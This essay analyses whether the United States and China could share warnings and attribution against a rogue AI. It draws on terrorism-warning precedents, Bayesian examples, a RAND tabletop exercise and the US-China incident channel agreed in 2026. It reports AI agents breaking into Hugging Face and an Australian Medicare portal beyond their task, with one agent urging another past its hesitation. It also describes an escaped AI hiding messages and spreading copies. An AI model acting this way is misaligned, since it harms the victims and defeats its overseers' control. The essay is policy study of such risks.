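From 2017 China detained perhaps a million or more people in Xinjiang, mostly Uyghurs, and defended this as a fight against terrorism and extremism. An American official who passed on a list of suspected militants could no longer assume that China would use it only to stop bombings. In 2020 the United States removed ETIM from its list of terrorist groups whose members may not enter the country, saying there had been no credible evidence for more than a decade that the group still existed. China was furious. The American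 claim was hard to reconcile with an announcement in February 2018, when American commanders in Afghanistan reported air strikes on training sites that they said ETIM used.

Russia and the United States had similar arguments about Chechens. In 2004 the United States gave asylum to Ilyas Akhmadov, a separatist minister whom Russia accused of terrorism. When the FSB wrote to the FBI about a Chechen immigrant in Boston in 2011, an FBI agent would have had some reason to wonder whether the Russian agency was after a terrorist or a political opponent.

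A rogue AI should be easier to agree on as an enemy than a terrorist group, because it has no homeland or persecuted supporters. But sharing information about it could still help a government repress its citizens. If the AI hid its messages in the encrypted traffic that Chinese citizens use to evade censorship, American advice on finding those messages might also help the police find the citizens. Chinese officials may also count a chatbot's subversive answers as a loss of control, so it would be better for the two governments to define a rogue AI by its actions than by the political content of its answers.

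### Cheap to send, easy to doubt

Hostile states warn each other mainly because the sender gives up so little. It doesn't have to trust the receiver or give it access to anything, and the American directive requires agencies to remove details that would expose their sources. Naming a particular target to an adversary is riskier and less common, according to the Post, but the United States had a reason to do so because Americans in Moscow might have been at the concert too. A warning also doesn't commit either state to friendlier relations. After the Crocus attack, the White House spokesman John Kirby said there would be no security assistance between the two countries, only a duty to warn.

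But a warning that is easy to send is also easy to fake. According to the AP report, President Hugo Chávez of Venezuela was suspicious when American officials told him in 2004 of a plot to kill him. The report also cites Steven Hall, a retired American intelligence officer, who wrote that Russians could see American offers to cooperate against terrorism as naive and look for ways to exploit them.

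An invented example shows how much the sender matters. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that an escaped AI is running on servers in Guizhou. If it is, they expect Washington to warn them 80 per cent of the time. If it isn't, they see a 20 per cent chance that Washington will send a false warning to trick China into switching off its own systems. When a warning arrives, the probability that it is true is

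(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31.

If they thought the chance of a false warning was only 1 per cent, the same message would raise the probability to 90 per cent.

A probability of 31 per cent may be enough to justify acting on a warning if the precaution is cheap. If a precaution costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L* when the warning is true, it is worth taking whenever the probability is above *C*/*L*. Extra guards at a concert hall cost very little compared with 144 lives, so Russia should have kept them there even if it thought the Americans were probably wrong. But if switching off a province's data centres cost half as much as the damage it would prevent, China would need to think the warning at least 50 per cent likely to be true.

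Washington would therefore do better to start by asking China to search for the AI. Suppose it describes a trace that Chinese engineers would find 90 per cent of the time if the AI were there, and 5 per cent of the time if it weren't. Finding the trace would raise the probability that the AI was there from 31 to 89 per cent. But China might suspect that American hackers had planted it. If the engineers thought they had a 50 per cent chance of finding such a trace even when there was no AI, finding it would raise the probability to only 44 per cent. Records that China had stored offline before the warning would be more convincing, because the Americans could not easily have altered them. The United States could also make its warning more credible by isolating its own infected data centres first, because it would be less likely to accept that expense if the warning were false.

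Sending the warning would also be harder than it was in the terrorism cases. An American company might well have built the AI, whereas the United States had not created the men who attacked Crocus City Hall. The duty to warn covers deliberate threats to kill, injure or kidnap people, so it would not clearly apply to an AI that had only copied itself onto foreign servers and might not yet threaten anyone. Officials worried about blame could use that uncertainty to justify waiting.

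The warning would also have to remain credible if nothing happened at first. The embassy in Moscow advised caution for 48 hours, and the gunmen attacked 15 days later. A rogue AI could stay dormant for much longer, so American engineers would need to keep telling their Chinese counterparts what they had found, even if it was nothing. The Chinese would also have to answer the Americans' questions, whereas the FSB apparently never answered the FBI's requests for more information about Tsarnaev.

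## Whether governments could tell a rogue AI from an enemy attack

American officials knew which terrorist group they were warning Moscow about in March 2024. But after a huge cyberattack, a government might not know whether to ask its rival for help or prepare to fight it. Attribution means working out who or what carried out an attack, and on whose behalf. It is often slow even when the attackers are people, and a rogue AI would probably make it slower.

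### How investigators attribute a cyberattack

To identify who carried out a cyberattack, investigators mainly use technical traces, intelligence and motive. Hackers tend to reuse code, rent servers from the same companies and work office hours, so the traces of a new attack may match an old one. Intelligence agencies can add intercepted messages, reports from spies and what they see from inside the attackers' networks. Investigators also ask who wanted the attack.

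Evidence about who launched a cyberattack can conflict. In February 2018, malicious software disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Some of the code resembled the work of North Korean hackers, but researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that someone had forged an important similarity. Russia had a clearer motive, because Olympic officials had banned its team over doping. In 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

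Governments can take weeks or months to publicly blame anyone for a cyberattack. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled satellite modems across Europe. The United States, Britain and the European Union did not publicly blame Russia until 10 May. Their officials may have been confident much earlier, but they had to agree on what to say and how much evidence to reveal.

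An autonomous system would weaken the evidence investigators use to trace cyberattacks. Its activity would not follow office hours, and it might write new code for every target. If it had stolen a state's hacking tools, the traces would point to that state.

Another problem, described in *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), is that no single party holds all the evidence. The victim sees the harmful actions and the network traffic, but can't tell from these which company's model is acting or whose account is running it. The company may have records that show this but not know about the damage. Human hackers cause the same difficulty, as the paper notes, but AI agents can act much faster and may do harm that nobody intended.

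Intelligence would help less if a rogue AI were responsible, because no official would have given an order for a spy to discover. If American agencies found no evidence of a Chinese order, they would have to decide whether China was innocent or had kept the order secret. Intercepted messages could still be useful if they showed that Chinese officials were as confused and frightened as American ones.

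Motive could be the most misleading clue. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, they were trying to pass a test. Most of them already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the grading software would also check how they had found it, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An investigator looking for a thief, a competitor or a foreign spy would have been very unlikely to think of that motive.

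### Which model acted, who ran it, and whether anyone ordered it

Officials would need to know which model acted, who built or ran it, and whether anyone ordered the attack. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes technical, operational and command attribution, and stresses that answering one question doesn't settle another. If investigators found that a Chinese model had attacked an American power grid, they would still need to determine whether a Chinese officer had ordered the attack, a criminal in another country had downloaded the model, or the model had acted on its own.

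The paper's tests suit a tribunal better than an emergency. To show who deployed a system, investigators need a record of the unit or commander that set it up and activated it. If a rogue AI copied itself, there would be no such record for the copy. A commander who did not order an attack can still be responsible if he failed to take reasonable measures against unlawful acts he should have foreseen. That standard is sensible in court, but officials in an emergency would need to distinguish a careless government from a hostile one, because the careless one might help them.

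The law gives governments little guidance. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) argues that the law of armed conflict assumes human operators, which leaves a gap when an AI starts a cyber operation.

Hugging Face found it much easier to tell whether an AI was involved in the attack on it than to tell whose AI it was. When it published its *Security incident disclosure — July 2026* (2026) on 16 July, the company was already confident that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack. It did not know which model the system used, but suggested either a commercial model with its guardrails bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

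Both guesses implied that a person had chosen the model for an attack, and both were wrong. Most of the attack came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards, and no person had directed it. OpenAI held the agents' written reasoning and the other evidence needed to answer all three questions.

OpenAI reported that one agent paused because it recognised that its task did not cover attacking Hugging Face. A second agent then told it to go ahead, and set a six-minute deadline, according to the same account. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) observes that when agents trigger each other's behaviour, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers in ways that are hard to separate.

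Outsiders can sometimes find AI activity without help from the company responsible. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, used public records, including a Portuguese web archive, to identify two crude, unsuccessful hacking attempts and many other intrusive requests. But the researchers could not firmly connect some of this activity to OpenAI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, a Russian-language report citing the Associated Press.

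### The Robot Insurgency exercise

The RAND exercises are the most direct evidence of how American officials might respond before and after learning that a rogue AI was responsible. RAND ran the scenario, called Robot Insurgency, four times over two months starting in spring 2025 and published the results that October. Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation.

The 50 participants were seven current or former senior American officials, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group was an official, while the third group had only one.

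The players, acting as the president's advisers, first learned of a vast cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and there were reports of similar attacks worldwide. Nobody told the players who was responsible. A week later in the game, they received confirmation that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had since spread around the world and begun to take control of factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

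Smith and colleagues report that, before the confirmation, the players had to choose between responses they saw as mutually exclusive, such as mobilising against China and working closely with it. Because the players did not know whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards more aggressive responses. If real officials reacted similarly, the two countries could be close to war by the time investigators established that neither had attacked the other.

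Once they knew the cause, all four groups said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital. Yet the players who wanted a back channel to Beijing also wanted ways to deter Chinese aggression. They saw China as a necessary partner that might also exploit the situation. This is more consistent with limited cooperation than with a common threat uniting rivals.

The players also wanted ways to find an AI's origin or owner quickly, and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They thought the government would need help from AI companies, which employ most of the experts, and from the owners of the affected networks, who hold much of the information.

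The exercises have two serious limits. Only the American side took part, so nobody played the Chinese officials who would have had to answer the back channel and might have suspected a trick. The scenario also revealed who had attacked after one game week, which let the players stop arguing about it, while real officials might have to choose between intelligence agencies that disagreed.

The sample was also small, and RAND made minor changes to the scenario between sessions. By comparison, a later RAND exercise about an AI-generated virus had ten sessions and 119 participants (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*). Still, four groups with quite different members agreed about China, so the result probably doesn't depend on who took part. It suggests that American officials would want to cooperate if they were certain that a rogue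 AI was responsible, but it doesn't show how they would become certain or what they would do if they were only 40 per cent sure.

### When the rival says it is a victim too

An invented example shows how officials might reach 40 per cent. Suppose that just after an attack they think there is a 70 per cent chance that a rival state did it, a 20 per cent chance that it was criminals, and a 10 per cent chance that it was a rogue AI. The rival's government then says the attack has hit its country too.

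The officials estimate how likely the rival would be to say this in each case. As in the Guizhou example, they multiply each estimate by the prior probability of that case, then divide each product by the total of 0.22.

| Attacker | Probability before | Chance the rival would say this | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | 70% | 0.1 | 0.07 | 32% |
| Criminals | 20% | 0.3 | 0.06 | 27% |
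| Rogue AI | 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 41% |

In this example, a rogue AI has gone from the least likely explanation to the most likely, though it is still probably wrong. That may be enough to start cooperating, because a government mainly has to be confident that its rival is innocent and doesn't have to identify the attacker first. The probability that the rival is innocent rises from 30 to 68 per cent. Players in the RAND exercises wanted China's help against terrorists as well as against a rogue AI.

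Whether 68 per cent is enough depends on which mistake would be worse. Let *A* be the damage from trusting a rival that launched the attack, and *B* the damage from treating an innocent rival as an enemy. Before the rival's message, cooperating is better only if 0.3*B* is greater than 0.7*A*, so *B* must be more than 2.3 times *A*. After the message, *B* only has to be more than about half of *A*. A government that feared accidental war more than deception should therefore cooperate without waiting for proof.

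However, this depends on believing the rival. The figure of 0.1 is based on the assumption that a guilty state would rarely claim to be a victim, but it would have an obvious reason to do so. If officials think a guilty state would make the claim 90 per cent of the time, the probability that the rival attacked rises to 81 per cent, and the probability of a rogue AI is only 12 per cent. Leaders may also discount a message because of who sent it, as Putin did with the American warning before the Crocus City Hall attack.

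American officials would therefore want to check the damage themselves. Satellites could show whether Chinese cities had lost power, and foreign companies could report whether their Chinese offices still worked. Real damage would not completely rule out a Chinese attack, because malware can spread back to the attacker's own country. In 2017 Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya malware against Ukraine, and it spread to Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft. But few governments would disable their own hospitals to support a lie, so widespread damage that American officials had confirmed would be much stronger evidence than a message.

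### How long attribution took in 2026

The RAND scenario allowed a week for attribution. Two real incidents in 2026 took longer, although the developer came forward in both.

| Event | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents gained access | 11–13 July | 18 June, American time |
| Victim detected it | By 16 July | Did not detect it |
| OpenAI identified its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
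| OpenAI notified the victim | 20 July | 10 September |

OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the events from a presentation OpenAI gave at a security conference. After Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI had been affected. On 19 July OpenAI began investigating suspicious activity in its own systems, and the next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI did not realise until then that it was investigating the same incident.

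For at least four days, then, OpenAI could have denied responsibility in good faith and been wrong. A government might pass on a similar denial from an AI company to its rival after an attack. If the truth came out a week later, the rival would probably think the government had lied. Officials would do better to tell the rival what they had and had not checked.

The early accounts also needed correcting. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the two companies at first gave materially different descriptions of how the agents got in. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that a later independent investigation found about 700 agents, not one or two. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face also corrected its account on 30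 July to say that the maintainers of the test the agents were taking had played no part in OpenAI's use of it. Such corrections are normal in an investigation, but a suspicious rival might see them as a changing story.

In the Medicare case, the delays continued after OpenAI knew what had happened. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Drawing on emails and text messages released to parliament, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not write to the Australian government for another four weeks. It then emailed an address for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check, and the prime minister's office heard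 about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay. The Australian investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

These delays might be shorter in a disaster, since an attack that killed 26 people would get everyone's attention. In this case, the portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the company had disclosed some incidents more slowly than it wanted and said it was dealing with the most severe first.

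In other ways these cases were easier than a real emergency would be. The agents weren't trying to stay hidden from governments for months, and OpenAI had records of what they had done. Neither victim was a hostile state that OpenAI or the American government might be reluctant to inform.

### When the AI comes from the rival's country

If an AI escaped from an American company and shut down Chinese ports, China would need help from the engineers it blamed. They would probably know more than anyone else about how to stop the AI, because they would have the original model and the records of its training and behaviour.

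Australia faced a mild version of this problem. *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (News, 2026) reports that Albanese's government expressed "extreme concern" to Altman, and that OpenAI later apologised and promised the affected agencies technical support. The government could accept that help despite its anger, and it did not have to rely entirely on OpenAI because its own cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, could assist the investigation. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) also offers to help develop ways for developers and governments to identify and disclose such incidents.

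But Australia is an American ally, and the incident did little damage. If an American AI broke Chinese systems, Chinese leaders would have to explain to an angry public why they were letting Americans advise on the repairs. They might also suspect that the escape was a cover story, particularly if the company did work for the American military. The American government might hesitate to admit what had happened, as the Soviet government did after Chernobyl.

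An admission would still be useful, because China would then know where to get technical help. The notification system American and Chinese negotiators discussed in September 2026 could cover autonomous actions that might look like an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*.

China would want evidence that nobody had ordered the attack. The best evidence would be in the company's records, which would also contain commercial and perhaps military secrets. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let three outside researchers work on its premises for a total of six days. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

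A team of scientists whom both governments trusted could do something similar. The governments would need to choose the team in advance, since they could easily spend six days arguing about its members. China would also have to start containing the AI before the team had finished. China could refuse to install American software but still use an American description of how to recognise the AI, which Chinese engineers could test.

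A hostile government might also order an attack and then claim that its AI had escaped. Its rival could test the claim by asking that government to isolate the servers behind the attack and explain how to find copies of the AI. A guilty government would lose much of its weapon by agreeing, but it might cheat by giving up only some of the copies, so the test would be useful but not conclusive. If the attacks stopped as soon as the rival made a political concession, officials would have good reason to suspect that somebody had been in control of them.

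### Steps that make sense whoever attacked

Players in the RAND exercises looked for "no-regret" responses, which would be sensible whoever had attacked. They wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have entered, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and driverless vehicles. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. One group pointed out that the government would need communications that did not depend on the ordinary telephone and internet networks, which a rogue AI might have compromised.

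Hugging Face did some of this on a small scale. Before it knew who was responsible, it fixed the weakness that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled stolen credentials. OpenAI's later request to cancel credentials was therefore unnecessary.

Hugging Face also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai on its own computers, and advised others to have such a model ready before an attack. Governments could do the same, or arrange for AI companies to give government investigators access to models without these filters.

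Cleaning up too quickly can remove evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt a damaged internal service in early July, it also cleared the messages its agents had been leaving for each other, before the people leading the response understood how important the messages were. Investigators should save copies of records offline before wiping a machine, because the copies would help them identify the attacker and might later help persuade a rival.

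Even a no-regret step can alarm a rival if nobody explains it, particularly when it involves military networks. Isolating civilian data centres is less threatening. Washington could isolate its own and then ask Beijing to isolate similar systems, and neither government would have to say whom it suspected.

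## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. It is the closest thing they have to a system for responding jointly to a rogue AI, but as of the third week of November they had not publicly explained how it would work. Their other commitments on AI are few and short. Officials have also described unwritten understandings, which are less reliable because the other side can later deny them.

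### From Lima to Beijing

The firmest commitment concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use them, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. They did not say how either country could verify the other's compliance. The statement also does not rule out using AI to detect missiles or recommend a response, so a rogue AI that corrupted a warning system might still deceive the person who had to decide.

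Official talks on AI made less progress. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) traces them to a meeting between Biden and Xi in San Francisco in November 2023, which led to the Geneva talks of May 2024. The two governments had scheduled a second round, but it did not take place after Donald Trump returned to office. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, they named AI as a promising area for cooperation but did not restart the talks.

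Before Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering three topics for a new dialogue. Fudan University lists them as advanced models that fail or escape control, autonomous weapons that misbehave, and large attacks by terrorists or criminals using open-source models. A rogue AI would fall under the first topic.

Trump and Xi apparently agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold talks on AI, but they left most of the details open. Fudan University (2026) later credited the summit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of comments by specialists, calls the promise of the newly announced channels uncertain. In July, Reuters still described the AI dialogue as planned.

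### The September statements

Before Xi came to Washington that September, US and Chinese economic officials met in New York and discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the risks discussed included AI agents behaving uncontrollably and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026).

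The White House announced the results on 25 September, and China's foreign ministry published its own list the next day. The American wording in the table comes from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh.

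| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| What it covers | Risks and benefits of "SI" | Risks and benefits of "AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

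The two texts agree on everything important. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. He wrote that Xi seemed to like the name, and the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and kept writing "AI".

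This is probably just a difference of vocabulary, but it could matter in an emergency. An official reluctant to send an embarrassing alert could argue that an ordinary agent breaking into a server wasn't a "super intelligence" incident.

Neither text requires a government to report anything. The Cold War agreement on nuclear accidents described the kinds of incident the superpowers had to report to each other. By contrast, Arab48 points out that the White House named no agencies, procedures or types of incident for the AI channel. Kelly and colleagues note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

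The leaders also spoke differently about AI. Xi said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump had written before the summit that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", and claimed this was China's position too, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

### Bessent's speech

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to protect both countries from shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times reports that he also warned against "illusions" about their differences.

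Exchanging testing methods would be more ambitious than sending warnings. Bucknall and colleagues counted model evaluations among the harder areas for rivals to cooperate on. Bessent spoke of methods but did not offer to share results. Knight and Singer recommended roughly the same limit.

As he described it, the channel may not cover incidents involving an AI of unknown origin, which is an important gap. Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), a Russian-language article based on the official text, quotes him as saying that each side would promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. But, as Hugging Face found in July, whoever detects an attack by an AI may not know who built it. If American investigators found such an AI on servers in Guizhou, it might not count as an incident involving an American model.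 The Cold War accidents agreement avoided this gap by also covering unexplained incidents.

### The Shenzhen meetings

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In its written account of the meeting, China called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The account did not mention American restrictions on chips.

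Trump told the other leaders that day that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow anything to "control or stifle" the technology. He also urged caution, according to Yonhap's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. His objection to regulation doesn't rule out a warning channel, since two governments can tell each other about accidents without regulating anyone, but it would be a bigger obstacle to joint limits on AI development.

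On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent also describes the agreement in two different ways, referring first to "any military decisions" and then only to "major military actions". The first version might forbid a warship's defences from firing automatically at an incoming missile, while the second probably would not. Being "involved" is also a weaker requirement than the "human control" that Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024, because an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds still counts as involved. China's written account supports the general idea of human control,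 so Bessent may well have described the conversation fairly, but a Chinese general could not look up exactly what Xi had promised.

Such an agreement would not restrain a rogue AI, but it could make an automatic strike on the wrong country less likely while officials try to find out who attacked them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, supports the understanding but told VOA that there are too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or worsen a war. Without them, commanders won't know which decisions they must make themselves.

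Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin that day, in the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. Their joint declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, and none mentions AI. The leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The declaration was a natural place to bring Russia into the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear decisions, but they did not do so. AI may have come up in private, but it is not among the topics reported in *Takeaways from the historic summit among Trump, Xi and Putin* (Kurtenbach, Leung and Madhani, 2026).

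It is unclear whether the dialogue round due in November took place. Reports of the Shenzhen meetings do not mention a separate session between AI specialists. The Korea Times had suggested that "the next exchange" meant the leaders' own meeting there. If so, the two governments could say they had kept their promise, but the meeting lasted an hour and also covered farm exports and Iran, which would have left little time for AI.

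They also don't describe a working channel or an alert sent through one. The Straits Times wrote on 19 November that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other, but that it was still unclear what this would cover and how it would work. This sounds weaker than the September promise to establish a channel. Governments might also keep a successful alert secret, as they often do with terrorism warnings.

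### What the incident channel still needs

The two governments first have to decide what would trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said he expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

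A rogue AI would have spread further by the time of an alert if governments waited for it to cause harm than if they reported its first break-in. Suppose its copies double every day, and it breaks into its first foreign server ten days before it disables a hospital. There would be about 1,000 times as many copies when the hospital was disabled as at the time of the break-in. But AI agents may gain unauthorised access fairly often, and officials who receive alerts about harmless cases every week might stop reading them carefully.

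Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, though an alert shouldn't wait until investigators know which has happened. She thought both leaders should hear quickly about incidents affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

These suggestions could be combined. Technical staff could exchange routine notices about break-ins, call each other urgently about serious damage, and wake their leaders if an AI reached nuclear systems. The routine notices would also give the staff practice, as missile launch notices did at the Cold War risk reduction centres.

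The channel also needs people to answer alerts. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Triolo thought it would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

Trade negotiators have managed much of the AI diplomacy so far because, according to Fudan University, they already meet frequently and have a fairly stable relationship. However, this could tie AI talks to trade disputes. The current trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and if it collapsed, the officials responsible for AI warnings might stop talking to each other. China has broken off military talks over unrelated disputes before. A technical office with its own staff and instructions would have a better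 chance of staying open.

Each government would have to learn of an AI incident before it could warn the other. Triolo said that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. China's general cybersecurity rules already require network operators to report serious incidents within hours, although operators might not recognise a misbehaving AI as one. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives large AI developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 15-day deadline might apply to an AI that was copying itself but had not yet endangered anyone, and the report would go to state officials rather than to whoever runs the channel in Washington.

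Trump's dislike of regulation could still affect a joint response if it leads him to oppose a national duty to report AI incidents. The duty would be modest, but companies might present it as one of the controls he has promised to oppose. He may accept it, because his own AI task force had named incident reporting as a priority.

Triolo expected the channel to remain useful when tensions were high, but thought its survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. An alert could reveal which companies had been careless, which of their defences had failed, and what American intelligence could see inside China. The governments could begin with an agreed form for recording the time, the type of system affected and the traces to look for, and leave anything more sensitive for later calls.

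### Chips and copied models

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Trump administration announced new measures to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips in overseas data centres. The United States already restricted direct sales of these chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad. The day after the announcement, Beijing threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead. Bessent said that the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, which he called second-tier, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them.

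Rules on remote computing might help against a rogue AI if they led data centres to verify who was renting their chips, because an escaped system might try to rent some under a false name. But the United States designed the rules to preserve its lead. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," Trump told reporters in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more. Fudan University prefers a different measure, on which the best American models were only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese ones in March 2026.

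American companies have also accused Chinese ones of copying their models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in early 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to extract answers from its Claude models.

These disputes would make it harder to share evidence about a rogue AI. Investigators learned why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face largely by reading the agents' written reasoning. But a large collection of a model's reasoning is also valuable for distillation, so if an American model escaped, its developer might refuse to give Chinese investigators the records that would best show what it was trying to do. A few short extracts would be much less useful for copying the model but might still help Chinese engineers recognise it.

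Each country suspects the other of seeking AI safety talks to gain an advantage. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said in July that Washington had sought AI talks because it feared China was pulling ahead, and they predicted more American controls. Trump said after the September summit that the Chinese "want to stop our progress". Some American critics of the talks think China wants to slow American restrictions on technology and gain time to catch up.

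Such suspicion is a good reason to keep the incident channel separate from proposals to slow AI development. Neither country loses much by learning that an AI has escaped. But the country that is behind may think a slowdown would keep it behind, and the leader may fear losing its lead.

The rivalry did not stop the talks in November. Beijing received Trump warmly two days after threatening countermeasures. Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned amid allegations involving a suspected Chinese spy. China's foreign ministry called the allegations groundless, and Bessent said they did not come up between Trump and Xi. In 1999, by contrast, accusations of spying ended the work between American and Chinese weapons laboratories. But one calm week is weak evidence, and the laboratories' work had already involved scientists visiting each other, whereas the AI channel had not yet exposed anything.

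### How much to expect

Analysts disagree about whether the September agreement could lead to further ones. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks its limited results may already be close to the most that current relations allow. China is behind the United States but close enough to believe it can catch up, so it has reason to keep competing. He supports dialogue to understand risks and build confidence, but wants tighter export controls alongside it.

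Sisson also expected no breakthrough in November, but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology would start by having the two countries discuss how each sees the risks and what each can do about them in its own system. This is the least demanding of these proposals, and it would fit the "safety in parallel" that Sheehan recommends.

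McGuire's lower expectations fit the published record better so far, because the two governments have added little to it since September. But it's too early to say they have reached a limit. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that a key test would be whether officials could turn the leaders' agreements into working arrangements, which would reduce the need for presidents to intervene in every dispute. Officials had had less than two months to do this when Trump reached Shenzhen.

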